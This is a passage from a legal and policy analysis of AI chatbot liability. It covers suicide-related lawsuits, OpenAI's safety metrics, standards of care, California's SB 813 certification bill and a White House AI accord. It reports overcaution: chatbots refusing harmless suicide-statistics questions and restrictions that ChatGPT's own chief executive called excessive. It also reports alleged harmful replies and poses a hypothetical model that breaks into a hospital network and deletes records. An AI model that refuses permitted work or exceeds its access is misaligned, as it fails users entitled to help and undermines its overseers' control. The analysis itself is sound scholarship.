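| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI reports results from retraining; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
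| November 2025 to January 2026 | Seven more suits against OpenAI; California's law takes effect | OpenAI adds principles for under-18s to its Model Spec and starts to roll out age prediction |
| February 2026 | A judge coordinates 12 suits | OpenAI announces a trusted-contact feature and new tests with long conversations |

The companies rarely link a change to a lawsuit. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI mentioned recent "heartbreaking cases" in its August 2025 post but did not name the Raines, and it has since described its safety work as independent of any litigation. Companies have a legal reason to be careful. In strict liability cases, California courts let a jury hear about safety changes a manufacturer made after an injury, so admitting that a lawsuit prompted a new safeguard could help the plaintiff.

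Timing alone is weak evidence that a lawsuit changed how a company trains its models, because a company can publish a blog post on the day it is sued but cannot retrain a model that quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, and said it had already made progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance.

New laws probably explain part of the rest. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California has required one since January 2026. Publicity also mattered. In written testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", and the hearing reached people who would never read a complaint. But the lawsuits produced much of that publicity. Treating the suits as one cause among several makes more sense than crediting any change to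 a single case.

Another way to judge the suit's influence is to compare the Raines' demands with what OpenAI now does. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they wanted mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI now offers optional parental controls and estimates users' ages instead of verifying everyone's. It has taken a different approach to the third demand, saying in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

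### OpenAI's measurements

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses 91 per cent of the time in an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Unacceptable responses fell by about three-fifths. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

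These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined an acceptable response. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The figures come from test answers, so they cannot show whether fewer users came to harm.

Even a low failure rate can affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT gave a harmful response to one in 1,000 of them, that would be 1,200 people a week. A jury hearing a case about one of those people may not be persuaded by a 99.9 per cent success rate.

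### Refusing too much

A company that fears such a jury may make its chatbot refuse whenever a conversation becomes sensitive. Suppose a detector ends any conversation that it classifies as suicidal, and it flags 95 per cent of people at risk and 2 per cent of everyone else. If 0.15 per cent of a million users are at risk, it will correctly flag 1,425 people and wrongly flag 19,970. About 93 per cent of the people it cuts off will not be at risk, including novelists, nurses and worried parents. Being cut off may also harm some of the 1,425, if they had told nobody else.

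There is some evidence that companies do err in this direction. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Google's Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, and often declined to give even basic statistics. ChatGPT directly answered some questions about how lethal different methods are. A company that counted only refusals could miss both that Gemini was refusing harmless questions and that ChatGPT was answering some dangerous ones.

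In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems, and that the company would relax the restrictions. Commercial pressure therefore limits how cautious a popular chatbot can become, and it could also weaken safeguards that work.

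If the allegations in recent suits are true, ChatGPT still engages in some dangerous conversations. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended a conversation in which he expressed suicidal thoughts nor alerted the emergency services. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive.

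Tort law does little for people a chatbot wrongly refuses to help. Someone who was refused would struggle to prove that a good answer would have prevented the harm, and someone who suffered only inconvenience has no claim. In a lawsuit over a harmful answer, the company's lawyers would have to tell the jury about these users, as a device maker's lawyers must describe the patients its device has helped. Developers could make that easier by measuring wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, and recording before release why they accepted the balance between them.

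### Which test should a court use?

The Raines' negligence claims raise the question of whether a court should hold OpenAI to ordinary reasonable care or to the malpractice standard, which would let the company rely on customary practice, as doctors can.

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, proposes three conditions for treating an occupation as a profession under this second standard. The work must depend on subjective judgement, it must carry a serious risk of bad outcomes, and society must need the service. Choi argues that software developers meet all three but is less sure about people who build AI models, because experts may come to agree on how to build models well and AI services were not yet essential when Choi wrote. Choi therefore favours strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply ordinary care where experts agree on a baseline and the malpractice standard where they don't.

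The choice between the malpractice standard and ordinary care could matter a great deal in *Raine*. Under the malpractice standard, OpenAI could call experts who think a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal user, and their view might be enough even if other experts disagreed. Under ordinary care, the jury would compare the dangers of continuing the conversation with those of stopping it. But no respectable school of thought recommends offering to draft a suicide note, so the malpractice standard would help OpenAI defend its written rule much more than the chatbot's alleged replies.

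Choi's case for strict liability depends partly on society losing little if liability makes AI services scarcer. That was easier to argue in 2024 than by February 2026, when OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. Hurwitz and Lu object to the malpractice standard because AI engineers have no licensing body, and that objection still holds.

In 2025, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that courts ask whether an AI system causes more harm than the average for humans and AIs doing the same task. An injured person would then not have to identify a mistake in the training process, which few outsiders could do.

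Suppose trained volunteers give a harmful reply in 10 of every 1,000 crisis conversations, and AI systems do so in 30. If each group handles half the conversations, the average is 20, so a chatbot with a rate of 25 is above the average and therefore negligent. If AI systems later handle 90 per cent of the conversations, the average rises to 28, and the same chatbot passes. When the average is calculated this way, the test becomes more lenient as worse machines replace people. It becomes stricter if the machines are better than the people they replace, so it may suit driverless cars better than crisis support.

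A court would also have to decide which humans to compare ChatGPT with. ChatGPT will probably look worse beside a trained crisis volunteer than beside a frightened teenage friend, so OpenAI would prefer the comparison with the friend. The Raines might reply that OpenAI should do better than a friend could, because it consults mental health experts and its systems had flagged hundreds of messages.

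### Do chatbots share people's idea of what is reasonable?

Developers use AI models to grade other models' responses, and some scholars have suggested that models might one day assist or replace juries. Both uses would be safer if models judged reasonable behaviour roughly as ordinary people do. To test whether they do, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco put 25 questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and to 500 people recruited online (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026). About half of the people gave the quantity they considered reasonable, such as the hours of notice a landlord gives before entering a home, and the rest gave the quantity they considered ideal.

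The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers. Their distribution still differed measurably from the human one on 23 of the 25 questions, although most of the differences were moderate. Several of the larger ones favoured companies or the government:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
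| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

The first of these is the most relevant to tort law. For a carmaker with $1 billion in profits, the typical person would expect $150 million of extra spending on safety, while the typical model's answer would be only $50 million. A developer that used a model to judge whether its own precautions were adequate might therefore get a more lenient answer than a jury would give. But the participants answered short questions without seeing any evidence, and a model that had read a full trial record might respond differently.

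The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. For instance, most gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. Their answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with degrees than to those of other participants. A developer that consulted a dozen models about a difficult rule would probably find less disagreement than among a dozen jurors, and could mistake that agreement for evidence that the rule was reasonable.

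## Proposals to let certified compliance limit liability

A chatbot company that trains its model carefully can't be sure a jury will agree that it did. An organisation called Fathom wants experts to settle that question before anyone is hurt, by checking AI systems against safety standards. Developers whose systems passed would get some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 originally offered very strong protection of this kind, but the version that became law in September 2026 offers almost none.

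Fathom objects that under negligence law, courts decide what reasonable care required only after an injury, and that the judges and jurors who decide are not experts. By the time a case reaches trial, AI may have changed so much that developers learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition up to date.

### What SB 813 first offered

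*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the March 2025 version of the bill, which Fathom sponsored. California's attorney general would have designated private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers. The attorney general would have judged the plan, the applicant's staff and the applicant's independence from the AI industry. Fathom hoped to become one of the designated organisations.

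Under the bill, a developer would have had to show a verifier that it took "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. It would also have had to disclose the risks it found, any incidents, and what it had done about them. Verifiers would have had to cover certain dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting autonomously. But the bill did not define heightened care or set a pass mark. Each verifier would have chosen its own tests and decided which updates needed a new certificate.

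If a system was certified when it injured someone, the certificate was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence covered both the developer and companies that used the system. The committee imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

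Suppose a certified developer discovers a fault that has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $10 million of harm, and could fix it for $20,000. The expected harm is $100,000, more than the cost of the fix, so under the Hand formula the developer would be negligent if it left the fault alone. If certification were a complete defence, the developer would owe nothing for the harm, and its main financial risk would be losing the certificate. The committee added that a company using certified software would have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional.

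### How the bill lost its shield

Lawyers for injured people opposed the bill, and so did the industry it would have protected. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company can already tell a jury it followed a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights because of a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and objected that the bill excluded industry from the verifying organisations. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on the work of ISO and ANSI instead.

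In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Companies that only used the system lost their protection. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

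This presumption would probably have protected developers less than it appears to. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so anyone with a case worth bringing would have had evidence to rebut it. It would also have done little against a strict liability claim, which does not depend on how careful the developer was.

McNerney then deleted the presumption as well, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to designate the verifiers, now called independent verification organisations. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet complained that this version lacked "clear incentives". Over the summer, the legislature dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on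 9 September.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate verifiers. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. Verifiers may charge developers market rates but cannot accept payment that depends on the result. No developer has to hire a verifier, and failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

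Most American courts already treat compliance with standards in much the same way. The clause should at least make it harder for a California judge to keep an audit from the jury, the way Pennsylvania's courts keep out ANSI standards. But it mentions only that an audit took place, so a plaintiff might use one that found problems. It may also be hard to apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the amendments that first included the clause, when the planned commission was going to publish standards for AI systems. Under the final law, the agency identifies standards mainly to judge verifiers, so a court may have to work out which audits qualify.

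### Other states and Congress

Fathom has also promoted independent verification outside California. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia enacted a law in April 2026 directing a legislative commission to study the idea, after votes of 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. In May, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that included a voluntary pilot programme. California has gone further than either state. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, he also approved a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expected the two California laws to be a first step towards more compulsory audits.

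An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 was the first state AI law to require audits, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material departures from it.

In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have a federal centre license verifiers and would require large developers to hire one twice a year. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license competing verifiers and hold both the verifiers and the AI companies to a public standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk. Neither has become law.

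### How much protection other laws give

SB 813's original defence closely resembled a Michigan law from 1996 that protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from liability. The law made an exception for companies that had deceived the FDA, but in 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could not use that exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023, effective in 2024.

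Texas's presumption for products that meet a mandatory federal safety standard is weaker. A plaintiff can overcome it by proving that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld important information from the government. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), the front seats of a family's Lexus collapsed backwards when another car hit it from behind, injuring two children. Toyota relied on the federal standard for seat strength. The jury found the standard inadequate, and a Texas appeals court upheld that finding.

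Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI, or a similar risk framework, and discovers its own violation through an internal review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not apply to an injured person's tort claim. The company could still offer its compliance to a jury as ordinary evidence of care.

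Marchant's proposal to partly protect carmakers that follow private standards such as UL 4600 falls between these laws. One way to give partial protection is to remove only punitive damages, as Connecticut did in 2021 for companies that suffer a data breach despite following a recognised security framework. Under a similar rule, Tesla would have owed about $43 million in *Benavides* instead of $243 million.

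| Law or proposal | What the company needs | Effect on an injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate in force at the time of injury | Defeats it, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The same certificate | Presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| SB 813 as enacted | An audit that followed an identified standard | Evidence only |
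| Michigan's former drug law | FDA approval, and compliance with it | Defeats it in nearly all cases |
| Texas product law | Compliance with a mandatory federal standard | Presumption, which proof of an inadequate standard can overcome |
| Texas AI law | Compliance with the NIST framework, and an internal review that finds the violation | None |

### Would a shield make companies safer?

Supporters of a shield argue that companies deserve to know in advance what the law expects of them. The older laws suggest that only strong protection provides that certainty. A drug company in Michigan could be almost certain that FDA approval would protect it, but a carmaker in Texas can meet every federal standard and still lose in court, as Toyota did. Under SB 813's original version, a developer would have known how to avoid lawsuits but not what to build, because each verifier could have interpreted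 heightened care differently.

A liability shield might also give companies a reason to commit publicly to voluntary standards, which makers of automated vehicles have avoided doing. The Michigan and Texas laws cannot show whether this would work, because drug companies and carmakers had to meet the federal requirements anyway. A legislature could more simply require an audit, as Illinois does.

Either approach needs enough competent auditors. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warned that they were scarce and that companies might produce paperwork instead of safety improvements. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups have called today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". A liability shield that took effect before there were enough competent auditors would reward companies for passing weak audits.

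The third argument is that certification before an accident avoids hindsight bias. But jurors may still judge the standard itself after an accident. In *Reavis*, they already knew about two injured children when they decided that the seat standard was inadequate. Michigan avoided this problem by keeping most cases away from juries, including any in which the company had been careless. Even if certification didn't limit liability, verifiers could help jurors by recording their risk estimates and reasons at the time of certification.

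### Lenient verifiers and unpaid victims

The Senate Judiciary Committee worried that verifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients. In Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act, chief executive Andrew Freedman argued that competition will work if verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes. A developer has good reason to find the most lenient verifier if a certificate defeats every lawsuit, but much less reason if a jury can consider whether the audit was careless.

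The American laws are a poor test of this, because federal agencies set the requirements. The closest precedent is European. The breast implant company PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, whose audits failed to uncover PIP's fraud. SB 813's ban on payment by results would not have changed that arrangement, since a developer can still choose its verifier and switch to another next time. Anthropic has suggested that government or pooled funding could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Having the state assign each developer a verifier would address that dependence more directly.

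Outdated criteria are also a danger, as *Reavis* illustrates. The federal seat standard dated from the 1960s, but Toyota had built the car in the early 2000s. Texas law let the jury consider that gap, whereas a complete defence would have made compliance with the old standard decisive. AI standards could become outdated much sooner, and California's agency may not set its first criteria for verifiers until 2028.

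The strongest objection is that a liability shield can leave injured people without compensation. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. Michigan's law prevented most Vioxx patients there from suing. Patients with an approved medical device face a similar barrier under *Riegel*.

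A legislature can limit liability and still compensate victims from another source. Since the 1980s, the United States has limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines and paid injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. SB 813 never included such a fund. Without one, a limit on punitive damages seems the most defensible form of protection for AI developers, because victims would still receive compensation and a jury could still find that the standard was too weak. The limit would weaken deterrence somewhat, so it should not protect a company that hid a known danger from its verifier.

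Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, has proposed a broader compromise in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A company that followed best practices would get a safe harbour, while one that wanted to try an unconventional approach could ignore them and risk being sued. This would leave some room for the innovation that Parchomovsky and Stein want to protect. Ball concedes that courts might gradually weaken the safe harbour, and that liability gives companies little incentive to guard against catastrophes.

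### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general). The one-page document commits them to internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

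On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

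The accord does not protect the companies from liability. Its commitments are about safety, and the president could not displace state tort law by signing an agreement with six companies. To limit the companies' liability, Congress would have to pass a law or a state legislature would have to change its state's law.

However, a broken commitment could probably be used as evidence. The companies promised controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Suppose one of them never introduces these controls, and its model breaks into a hospital's network and deletes patient records. The hospital's lawyer could cite the promise to argue that the company knew of the danger and thought the controls were feasible. Courts already accept a company's internal safety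 rules as evidence of what reasonable care required.

The accord is not a statute, so breaking it would not be negligence per se, and the company could still argue that it had promised more than reasonable care requires. The hospital would also have to prove that the missing controls would have prevented the break-in. This would be harder if the company had only missed the deadline for hiring an auditor, because an auditor might not have found the fault by March.

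The promises may also matter outside negligence cases. A state attorney general could argue that a company misled customers by advertising a commitment it did not keep. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match their legal obligations and what they tell regulators. This advice is sensible for each company, but it could lead companies to promise less.
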